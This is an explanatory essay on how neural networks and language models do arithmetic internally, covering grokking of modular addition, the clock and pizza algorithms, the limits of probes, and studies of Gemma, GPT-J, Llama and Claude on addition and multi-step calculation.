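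On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 5 = 3 (mod 12), because dividing 15 by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. Addition modulo P works the same way on a clock with P hours, numbered 0 to P − 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It read two numbers and an equals sign, and scored each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. The model soon got all of these right, but it failed on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

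### Adding angles by multiplying

The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. All 113 numbers then lie on a circle, and the network stores the coordinates of each point, cos(wa) and sin(wa).

To add b, it has to turn the point for a through the angle wb. A turn through an angle y takes the point (1, 0) to (cos y, sin y) and the point (0, 1) to (−sin y, cos y). The point at angle x is cos x times the first of these starting points plus sin x times the second, so the turn takes it to

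cos x · (cos y, sin y) + sin x · (−sin y, cos y)

This is the point at angle x + y. Setting x = wa and y = wb gives its coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention and MLP layers compute approximately these products. The last step compares the result with the angle of each candidate answer c:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

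For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output matrix can compute this score as a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866. The number 5 is at 150°, with cosine −0.866 and sine 0.5. The products give

cos(w(a + b)) = (0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(0.5) = 0

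sin(w(a + b)) = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (0.5)(0.5) = 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90°, the angle of the number 3. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9 scores −1. The two angles add up to 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, so the method gets 3 without checking whether the sum has passed 12.

With 113 numbers and k = 1, the answers next to the right one would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

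### Evidence from the weights

The matrix that turns the MLP's 512 neurons into scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues projected the neurons' activations onto each direction and found that cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. They took the directions from the model's output weights and trained no classifier to find them, so a probe can't have done the addition.

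They also deleted parts of the computation. The table gives the loss, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the right answer. A model that gave every answer the same probability would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons | 0.00000012 |
| Delete the ten directions from the neurons | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |

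Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the final scores also raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. This test concerns only the output, so the deletions in the neurons are better evidence about the computation inside. Those deletions are also far more precise than the deletion of grammatical relations from BERT, which removed nearly all of BERT's dimensions. The clock arithmetic model got slightly better when it kept only ten of 512 directions.

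The mechanism formed well before it affected accuracy on new pairs. From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, the model's performance on the training pairs depended increasingly on the five frequencies, but it still failed on new pairs. Accuracy on new pairs rose once weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had removed much of what the model had memorised. During those 8,000 passes, a researcher could have found a growing part of the mechanism inside the model, even though the model's answers showed no sign of it.

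### What probes would have found

Probes for the input a and for the answer would both succeed without revealing how the network adds. A probe for a would identify every number correctly from its activation at the start of the network, but so would a probe on an untrained copy. This is because 113 random vectors of 128 numbers each are almost certainly linearly independent, and a linear probe can assign any labels to linearly independent vectors. A probe for the answer would succeed on the neurons because the model's output matrix is already a linear classifier for the answer.

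A researcher who expected school arithmetic might look for a carry, meaning whether a + b reaches 113. The angle of the sum doesn't contain it. On the 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 and 1 + 2 both end at 3, but only the first sum passes 12. The angles of a and b together do determine the carry, but not in a form that suits a linear probe. If c is the correct answer,

carry = (a + b − c) / 113

so a linear probe needs to recover the sizes of these three numbers from their cosines and sines. The cosine and sine at frequency k can explain only a limited share of the variance in a number's size:

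share(k) = 6 / ((P² − 1) sin²(πk/P))

For P = 113, a wave with k = 1 would explain 61%, but the network's five frequencies together explain only 0.6%. The same limit applies to the carry, because a, b and c are uncorrelated. A linear probe for the carry would therefore almost completely fail in an idealised network that holds only the angles of a, b and their sum at these five frequencies.

A nonlinear probe could identify a and b from their angles and compute the carry on its own. It could score 100%, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network adds with carries. Real activations also contain small components at other frequencies, from which even a linear probe might learn something about the carry. But the model performs better without those components in its neurons, so the linear probe's success would be misleading too.

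Probing for cos(w(a + b)) can reveal the mechanism. In the idealised network, a linear probe for this quantity would succeed at the five frequencies the network uses and fail at the other 51, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full set of numbers. That pattern would be strong evidence for the mechanism, but a researcher has to think of looking for it. Nanda and colleagues got their first evidence from periodic patterns in the weights and activations. Researchers have since found trigonometric features in large language models too.

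Knowing about these waves doesn't solve the problem for every task. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier studies of multiplication modulo a prime found that the network used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. The paper instead describes each number by an exponent. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. This is also addition on a clock, but with the numbers arranged in a different order, so a search for waves over the usual order can miss it.

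Finding waves somewhere in the network is also not enough to show that it computes the sum. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) argues that a network that adds must also combine a factor from a with a factor from b. In the paper's image-generating model, the attention layer's output contained the separate factors, and the following MLP contained their products. A probe that found only cos(wa) would show only how the network represents the input a.

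### Pizza instead of a clock

Even a probe for the right trigonometric quantity may not identify the method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a second procedure that gives the same answers in a network with numbers arranged on circles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they called the first procedure the clock and the second the pizza, because the second uses points inside the circle.

The pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the points for a and b:

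midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. The first factor can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre, but doubling the angle gives the same direction either way. The network can do the doubling with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. The score becomes

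score(c) ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

For 10 and 5, the midpoint is (−0.183, −0.183), at an angle of 225°. Doubling the angle gives 450°, or 3 o'clock, as before. But the midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre, so the right answer scores 0.26 instead of 1. For 1 and 2, which have the same sum on the clock, the right answer scores 0.97. The procedure fails for opposite numbers because their midpoint is the centre of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

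Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle but some come close. Their pizza network had trouble with nearly opposite pairs on any single circle, and it made up for this by using several main circles. With only one of them left in place it got 32.8% of pairs right, and with three it got 91.4%. The network also had three further circles, each arranged so that pairs nearly opposite on a main circle were close together. These were plainly visible in the trained network, and a probe would have found them, but removing them lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%.

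### Tests that tell the two apart

A probe for a, for b or for the answer would succeed on both clock and pizza networks, so Zhong and colleagues tested how the networks' output scores depend on the inputs. Their first measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score changes with small changes to the vector for a and to the vector for b. These two gradients should be the same in a pizza network, which adds the vectors first, but should generally differ in a clock network, which multiplies them.

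The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses the factor that depends on a − b. It is the average standard deviation of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference, divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference largely determines the score, as in the pizza.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (pizza) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
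| Ordinary attention (clock) | 33.36% | 0.85 |

The first network's attention weights were fixed and equal, which forced it to add the two vectors almost directly. Its symmetric gradients are therefore largely a result of the design. A transformer with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024 is more informative because it could have multiplied the vectors. It scored 0.995 and 0.156 on the two measures, so it also appeared to use the pizza algorithm.

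We can also compare the formulas directly with the scores. On single circles of the first network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. So a fairly good fit to the clock formula doesn't rule out a pizza. In theory, the best multiple of the clock formula explains 8/π², or 81%, of the variance in a perfect pizza's scores. In the network that added modulo 113, the clock formula explained 95%, which is too much for a pure pizza.

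Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the ordinary attention the network kept, and found a fairly sharp change from the pizza procedure to the clock procedure as that share rose. But only 34% of their successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Among transformers with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the two procedures may not describe these networks.

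### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both procedures follow one template. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. A clock with a prime number of hours can't be divided up exactly in this way, but each neuron can respond to numbers near one part of a circle, and a few frequencies together leave a single answer. They proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of P.

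McCracken and colleagues describe the input to a first-layer neuron as a wave in a plus a wave in b. This differs from the earlier finding of products partly because Nanda and colleagues described neurons after ReLU, which can itself turn a sum into something like a product. McCracken and colleagues present their template as a shared strategy, and they accept that very different clock or pizza circuits can carry it out, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures.

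He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explained how many such neurons produce the sum together. In their networks, each neuron had its own phase φ, a shift of its wave, and the phase of its output weights was twice as large. The phases were spread evenly round the circle. If squaring replaces ReLU, as in their theory, averaging over the phases gives

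average of [cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)]² cos(wc + 2φ) = cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c))

One neuron's contribution is noisy, but the noise cancels out over many neurons, leaving the clock's score multiplied by the square of the pizza's factor. The score from this design, which adds the two inputs before any nonlinear step, therefore depends on a − b.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and concluded that the clock doesn't occur naturally in practice. They took the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to first-layer neurons that shared a frequency. In the supposed clock network, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in these inputs, which formed the same disc of midpoints as in the pizza network. They also trained 703 networks of each design and found that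 neurons in the two kinds of transformer responded most strongly to similar pairs of numbers. Neither of the older measures always distinguished the designs.

This is good evidence against two sharply separate classes in the first layer, but the two designs still differ on some of the paper's measures. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, they were only 0.03 apart in the pairs that neurons preferred, but 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity. The text calls the distance between the designs small, while the accompanying table describes the second figure as a very strong difference. A few first-layer neurons in the ordinary transformers also responded to a + b jointly, which suggests that attention was doing some of the multiplication. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* describes both designs as having pizza neurons in the first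 layer and clock interactions in later layers and the scores. The networks share this strategy but don't all combine the two inputs in the same way, so whether they use one algorithm depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers.

Networks that learn the same algorithm can differ in which neurons affect the output. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31 with several training rules and found the same wave-based computation in every network that generalised after a delay. With the standard rule, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer had outgoing weights less than a tenth of the average size, so they barely affected the output. When every neuron received an equally strong training signal, all of them took part in the computation. A probe reads activations, not outgoing weights, so in the network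 trained with the standard rule it could take its answer from neurons that the model hardly uses.

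## Sums in language models: a right answer behind a wrong output

Pretrained language models learn to add from ordinary text, and nobody fully understands how. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, nearly every pair of three-digit numbers with a sum below 1,000. It got about 1% of them wrong (3,329 of 319,972). They trained probes on the model's activation at the equals sign, just before it writes the answer. The probes recovered the correct answer about as well as Gemma's own answer, even though Gemma had got half of the sums used for probing wrong.

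### Two answers in one activation

Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and in all but one of its errors the hundreds digit was wrong, so Sun and colleagues probed for that digit only. They chose 800 sums, spread evenly over the digits 2 to 9, and used 560 for training and 240 for testing. An activation x consists of 2,304 numbers. They compared four probes:

- Regression: the digit is w·x + b, rounded to a whole number.
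- Logistic: the usual linear probe, with a score for each of the ten digits.
- Nonlinear: the usual nonlinear probe, with 512 hidden units.
- Circular: two weighted sums, w₁·x and w₂·x, give a point in a plane, and the digit is 10θ/2π, where θ is the point's angle.

Sun and colleagues call only the regression linear. They used the circular probe because of how the activations were arranged. When they plotted the activations along their main directions of variation, the hundreds digits formed no clear pattern at layer 15 but lay roughly in a circle at layer 25.

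The regression failed at every layer. The other three improved with depth, and their accuracy for the model's answer levelled off at about 92% in the last four or five of the 26 layers. Their accuracy for the correct answer also exceeded 90%. A probe that only read Gemma's answer would get the correct digit in only half of these cases. A probe with 90% accuracy must have found the correct digit in at least 80% of the sums that Gemma got wrong, even if it made no mistakes on the rest.

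Gemma may have computed the right digit but failed to output it, or the probe may have added the two numbers itself.

### How far the two numbers alone would take a probe

The hundreds digit of a sum is the total of the two hundreds digits, plus 1 if the remaining two-digit parts add up to 100 or more. There are 320,400 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers with a sum below 1,000. Counting through them gives the best possible accuracy for a predictor that knows only some of the digits:

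| Digits known | Correct hundreds digits |
|---|---|
| Both hundreds digits | 56.7% |
| Both hundreds and both tens digits | 96.1% |
| All six digits | 100% |

A linear probe can reach 100% too, if the activation holds the values of the two numbers accurately. Below 1,000, the hundreds digit never goes down as the sum goes up, so the probe can add the two values with its weights and check which hundred the total falls in. The tens and ones digits keep returning to 0. If the activation holds the two numbers separately, a linear probe can get at most about 78% of tens digits and 75% of ones digits right over these pairs, by the argument used earlier for the last digit of a sum. A nonlinear probe could get every digit right. So the digit that Sun and colleagues probed is the only one that even a linear probe might always get right from the two numbers alone.

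The probe would not need exact values. If its estimate of a sum is off by e, and the sum is equally likely to fall anywhere within its hundred, the chance of a wrong hundreds digit is |e|/100. Normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 have an average size of about 8, which would give 92% accuracy. The actual test was probably harder, because many of the sums Gemma got wrong may be close to a multiple of 100. About two thirds of its wrong answers also had a wrong tens digit, but only 16% had a wrong ones digit, a pattern that answering 595 instead of 605 would produce.

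The regression's failure counts against the idea that the probes added two stored values. If both values were available as accurate weighted sums, the regression should have been able to add them. But it had to fit 2,305 parameters to 560 examples, so it may have failed for lack of data.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the probe does the adding itself by training nonlinear probes at layer 5 to read the digits of the two numbers. These probes were 88% to 100% accurate, yet probes for the sum became accurate only at much later layers. The researchers argue that a sum probe able to add should have succeeded as soon as the numbers were available. This makes it unlikely that the probe can add any numbers it finds, but the sum probe had a harder task. The digit probes were trained on the digits, while the sum probe had to find the digits and add them with one hidden layer, using only the totals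 as labels. Later layers may also arrange the two numbers in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues favor the more cautious explanation that the probe refines partial and noisy information about the result.

### A misplaced boundary

A probe can decode the correct digit even if Gemma never represented it separately from its own answer. Suppose the activation contains a good estimate of the sum, but the last layers switch the hundreds digit from 5 to 6 at 612 instead of 600. Gemma would then get that digit wrong for every sum from 600 to 611. A probe trained on correct answers would put the boundary at 600, and a probe trained on Gemma's answers would put it at 612. Both would succeed by reading the same estimate. In this example, Gemma has done most of the addition, so the probe's success reflects the model's work, but Gemma never computes a correct digit that a later layer then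 replaces.

One could test how much of the addition the probe does by changing its target, as Jin and Rinard did for robot programs. The experimenter would replace the second number b with 1,099 − b, which turns 100 into 999 and 999 into 100, and train a new probe on the same activations to predict the hundreds digit of a + (1,099 − b). For 215 + 430, the target sum would be 215 + 669 = 884 instead of 645. Gemma does not need 884 to add 215 and 430, but a probe that adds two stored values should do about as well on this target, since only the sign of its weights for b has to change. To keep the tasks comparable, the experimenter would use only pairs for which both sums are below 1,000.

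A much lower score on the altered target would be good evidence that the original probe depended on Gemma's addition. A high score would be harder to interpret, because a probe could also calculate the altered sum from the real one, as 1,099 + 2a − (a + b). Editing the activations, which Sun and colleagues did not do, would also help. If pushing an activation towards the correct digit fixed Gemma's answer, that would show that later layers can use the information the probe reads.

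### Detecting errors in sums and word problems

Sun and colleagues next trained five detectors to predict whether Gemma's hundreds digit would be correct. Some compared the outputs of two probes, one for each answer, and another was a single nonlinear classifier. Most exceeded 90% accuracy in the later layers, and the best reached about 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Errors are much rarer in normal use than in this balanced sample. In 10,000 ordinary sums with 104 errors, a detector that is 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers would catch about 99 of the errors but also flag about 495 correct answers. Only one in six flagged answers would be wrong.

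The researchers also used word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. They kept problems that need only addition, put in new three-digit numbers, and had Gemma write each step as an equation. In a harder test, Gemma explained its steps in its own words. These are the approximate best accuracies in percent:

| Setting | Model's answer | Correct answer | Error detector |
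|---|---|---|---|
| Sums alone | 92 | over 90 | 95 |
| Word problems, steps as equations | 92 | 80–90 | 80–90 |
| Word problems, free wording | 87 | 69 | 72 |

Detectors trained only on plain sums reached about 85% on the steps written as equations. This suggests that Gemma represents these sums similarly in both settings, although the text just before the reading is also nearly the same, with two numbers joined by a plus sign and then an equals sign. The probes in the last row, also trained on plain sums, transferred less well.

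When a detector flagged a step, Sun and colleagues told the model that the step looked suspicious and had it redo the sum. With the best wording, the model corrected 21 (11.8%) of the 178 real errors that the detector had caught, and it changed none of the 22 correct steps flagged by mistake. So asking again seldom produced the correct digit, even when that digit was probably decodable.

### What the output already reveals

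A detector might also succeed by using signs that a sum is difficult or that the model's confidence is low. An error is more likely when the model gives the digits 5 and 6 almost equal scores, and the last layers contain those scores. Sun and colleagues compared their detectors only with a baseline that always gives the most common label, so their results don't show how much the activations help predict errors beyond the confidence visible in the model's output.

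In other studies, output confidence accounts for much of the result. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for it removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compared a detector that used only output information with one that also used activations. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random error above a random correct answer. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, but the Qwen model's detector had little room for improvement because the identifier alone already gave it an AUROC of 0.983.

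A probe can also have little room to improve on predictions made from the question alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than the strongest baseline built from the prompt, a difference within the variation between test splits. The paper points out that a model has to represent its decision to refuse a question but need not represent whether its answer is true. Sums are a special case because the prompt determines the right answer, whereas a probe can't work out a historical fact from the question alone.

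Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains for factual questions in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They averaged the difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then used the resulting direction to choose among candidate answers to new questions. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, this beat choosing the answer with the highest average token probability by 9.7 points for the smallest Llama model and 22.1 points for Gemma 2 2B. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 28.7% to 80.4%.

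The TruthfulQA result needed a direction trained on TruthfulQA itself. In the three smaller models, the ARC direction improved TruthfulQA accuracy by only 4.8 to 12.9 points, so the larger gain could depend partly on how that test phrases its correct answers. The method also separated prepared answers better without improving the answers a model wrote itself. When Armstrong and colleagues used it to choose among five generated answers to trivia questions, accuracy was 35.3%, against 36.0% for the model's default answer. A perfect choice would have given 46.7%.

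### Numbers on a helix

To judge whether a model can compute a sum and then lose it, it helps to know how models add. Researchers have proposed four accounts, which rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Account | Models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers on a helix | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Fitted curves and edits to activations |
| Many narrow heuristics | Llama-3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Edits to neurons, with probes to find the relevant layers |
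| Parallel paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Traced features and edits to them |
| Four stages | Mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Linear probes and early readout of the answer, without edits |

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They describe a number a with nine values, the number itself and its position on four circles:

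B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and "helix" here also refers to the line combined with all the circles. The circle with T = 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it represents the last digit. For example, 27 is at 252° on this circle and 35 is at 180°. These angles add up to 432°, which is equivalent to 72°, the position of every number that ends in 2. On the circle with T = 100, their angles of 97.2° and 126° add up to 223.2°, the position of 62. The number 162 has the same position on this circle, but a different position on the line.

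To test whether the models use these values, they ran a model on a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's activation with one rebuilt from the helix for a. They then measured how much the score of the correct answer to a + b rose. These are the best results in GPT-J:

| Replacement for the activation | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| Complete original activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
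| Circles without the linear part | 6.83 |
| Nine main directions of variation | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix recovered most of the effect with nine values. It also worked on numbers it wasn't fitted to, while a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Deleting the helix directions hurt addition about as much as deleting the entire activation. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add. For some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the nine main directions worked better than the helix, so the activations have structure that the helix doesn't capture.

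In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix that represents the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that multiplies the sines and cosines. Their evidence that the model represents numbers on circles and represents the sum is stronger than their evidence that it uses the clock algorithm rather than the pizza algorithm.

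The linear part alone would be too imprecise to explain GPT-J's accuracy at addition. A line fit GPT-J's representations of numbers with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions on that line gave the exact answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right.

GPT-J's mistakes also fit the helix. When it gave a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Numbers that differ by 10 have the same position on the circles with T = 2, 5 and 10, so only the largest circle and the linear part separate them. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the ones digits required a carry, which is evidence against a failure to carry as the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead suspect the final step, where the model gives high scores to answers 10 apart and slightly favours smaller ones. If so, the model had computed a mostly correct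 sum before it gave the wrong output.

### Narrow rules and parallel paths

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models add with a "bag of heuristics". They first swapped activations between prompts to find the parts of Llama-3-8B that matter for arithmetic. To narrow down where to look, they also used linear probes, which recovered the answer accurately only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards. They used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the probes couldn't distinguish the correct answer from the model's answer.

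About 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the model were enough to reproduce most of its performance. Many responded to simple patterns. For 226 − 68, one neuron responded because the result lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to a particular remainder. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern, counting a match when the overlap exceeded 60%.

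Silencing all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on prompts that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. Silencing neurons for several patterns that fitted the same prompt reduced accuracy much more than silencing the same number of neurons for unrelated patterns. These results support the claim that many partial rules together produce the answer.

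Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. The prompts answered wrongly had more relevant neurons on average, so a shortage of neurons did not cause the errors. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. As in GPT-J, the model seems to have had much of the necessary information but failed to give the right number the highest score.

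*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Anthropic of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a simpler division of work between parallel paths, in which one path estimates the size of a sum and another finds its last digit. The second path uses features that work like entries in a lookup table. One feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. For 36 + 59, if the first path narrows the answer to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 has the right ending. If the size estimate is poor, the answer could be wrong by 10 but still have the right last digit, which is the most common kind of numerical error in GPT-J.

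### Where the accounts disagree

The helix, the heuristics and the parallel paths are largely compatible. A neuron that responds to even numbers can use the circle with T = 2, one that responds to a last digit can use the circle with T = 10, and one that responds to a range can use the largest circle and the linear part. Neurons of the last two kinds would also serve the two paths in Claude. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves with these periods to the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons, and the fitted values preserved about 75% of the performance achieved with the real inputs. The rules described in one study may therefore be the ways individual neurons use the helix described in the other.

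The helix and heuristics accounts differ more on whether the model forms a single representation of the sum before choosing an answer. The helix account requires one. In the heuristics account, many neurons can promote answers independently, although some respond to one operand and pass information to later layers. The evidence for a helix of the sum is strong in GPT-J and weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly on the closely related Llama-3-8B, so some of the disagreement may reflect a difference between models.

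*Addition in Four Movements* proposes a sequence that looks more like school arithmetic. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, linear probes detected the form of the addition first, then carries and sums, then the digits of the result. Finally, the answer received the highest score. Probes for carries began to improve around layer 14 and were nearly perfect by layer 19. Probes for the digits levelled off after layer 28.

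These results are weak evidence that Llama carries digits when it adds. As in the example with two digits, a linear probe can compute both carries and sums from the separate digits, so accuracy might have improved only because attention had brought the two numbers to the last position. Probing for the numbers themselves at the same layers would test this.

The ones digit of the result is better evidence. In late layers, probe accuracy is well above the roughly 75% that a linear probe could reach from two separate numbers, so the model must have combined them by then. But the stages overlap. Applying the model's output matrix to earlier layers gives the correct answer the highest score by layer 27 in about 46% of test sums, before the digit probes level off.

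The paper acknowledges that its probes don't show what the model uses. A direct test would reverse the carry from the ones place at layer 19. If later layers use that carry, the answer should change by exactly 10 and keep its last digit. If the edit instead alters the stored numbers, the last digit should often change too.

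## Calculations with several steps: are the partial results there?

To work out 2 + 3 × 3, a person first gets 9 and then 11. A language model that answers straight away writes only the 11, so if it computes the 9, the 9 exists only in its activations. A probe for this partial result could itself compute the 9 from the numbers in the question, as with single additions, or by subtracting the 2 in the question from the answer, 11.

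### Reading a middle layer with the model's own output matrix

The logit lens reads activations without a trained probe. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes it as applying the model's own output matrix to the activations of earlier layers. The test of when legal moves appear in Othello-GPT used the same method. The matrix comes from the model's original training, so the lens can't learn to multiply 3 by 3 or memorise the results. But the lens finds a value only if the activation holds that value in the form the model uses for output. A high score for 9 can also mean only that 9 is a rival candidate for the final answer.

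Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, applied the lens to Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. They built 8,547 expressions with two operations on numbers from 1 to 9, with and without parentheses, and kept the 4,401 that the model answered correctly. In 2,799 of these (63.6%), the partial result became the highest-scoring token at some layer from 16 to 27, the last. It always took the top place after that layer's MLP, not after its attention step. (The description of the method mentions the ten highest-scoring tokens, which would be a looser test.)

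Some of these hits need no partial calculation. In 670 of the 8,547 expressions, the partial result equals the answer, as in (2 + 3) × 1, so it reaches the top whenever the model answers correctly. In about 2,000 others, it equals a number in the expression, as in 4 + 3 × 1, so the model could have copied it. These expressions may well be overrepresented among the correct answers. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues don't report how often a number that the calculation doesn't need reaches the top, so we can't tell how far 63.6% exceeds that rate.

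A linear probe trained to predict the partial result fitted well from the first layer on, about sixteen layers before the lens detected anything. The probe probably computed much of the result itself, since a weighted sum of two digits gives their sum exactly and, for digits from 1 to 9, explains 88% of the variance in their product.

To see where the calculation depends on attention, they set one layer's attention output to zero at a time. Without attention in layer 0, the first layer, the model got 95.7% of the expressions wrong. The next highest error rates were 42.2%, 24.2% and 21.1%, for layers 1, 7 and 5. Partial results also appeared less often in the lens, with the largest drops in layers 5, 11 and 19 according to the text, but in layers 9, 13 and 19 according to a figure caption. However, attention has to bring the numbers together before the model can compute anything from them,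 so removing it should damage both the partial result and the answer. A better test of whether the model uses the partial result would be to change the 9 to an 8 inside the model and check whether it answers 10.

### Before or during the written steps

When a model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, the partial results appear in the text, but the model may have computed them before writing them. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* gave language models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models first restated the equations and then wrote "B = 5", "A = 1 + 5" and "A = 6". The table gives the highest accuracy, in percent, that any linear probe reached on Qwen2.5-7B before and after the model began to write. C is a variable that is defined in a longer version of the problem but isn't needed to solve it.

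| Value | Before writing | While writing |
|---|---|---|
| B (partial result) | 50.5 | 100 |
| A (answer) | 17.9 | 97.4 |
| C (not needed) | 43.7 | 23.7 |

The paper counts a value as derived once a probe exceeds 90%, and concludes that the models compute both values while writing. The first version (December 2024) asked whether models "think to talk" (settle the answer and then explain it) or "talk to think", and concluded that they solve one-step subproblems before they start to write. In the revised version, no expression appears in both the training and the test problems. This matters because only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a single-digit result, so a probe trained on all of them can memorise the results and needs only to recognise the expression.

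The causal tests replaced activations with those from a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time, while keeping the written text fixed. Replacing activations in the written reasoning often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, and the last few steps had the most effect. Replacing activations in the original question had little effect. Similarly, the "5" in "B = 5" depended on the restated equation just before it, and hardly at all on the same equation in the question.

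This is good evidence that the model takes its answer from the written steps when they are there. But once "A = 1 + 5" is written out, the model doesn't need any result it may have computed earlier, so the experiment can't rule out that such a result existed and went unused.

The timing also depends on the task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) decoded final answers before any written reasoning on its chosen tasks, and pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the answers. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same for a model's decision to call an external tool. Editing the activations flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. A model can often make such choices without working through a chain of steps.

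### Copies of the question

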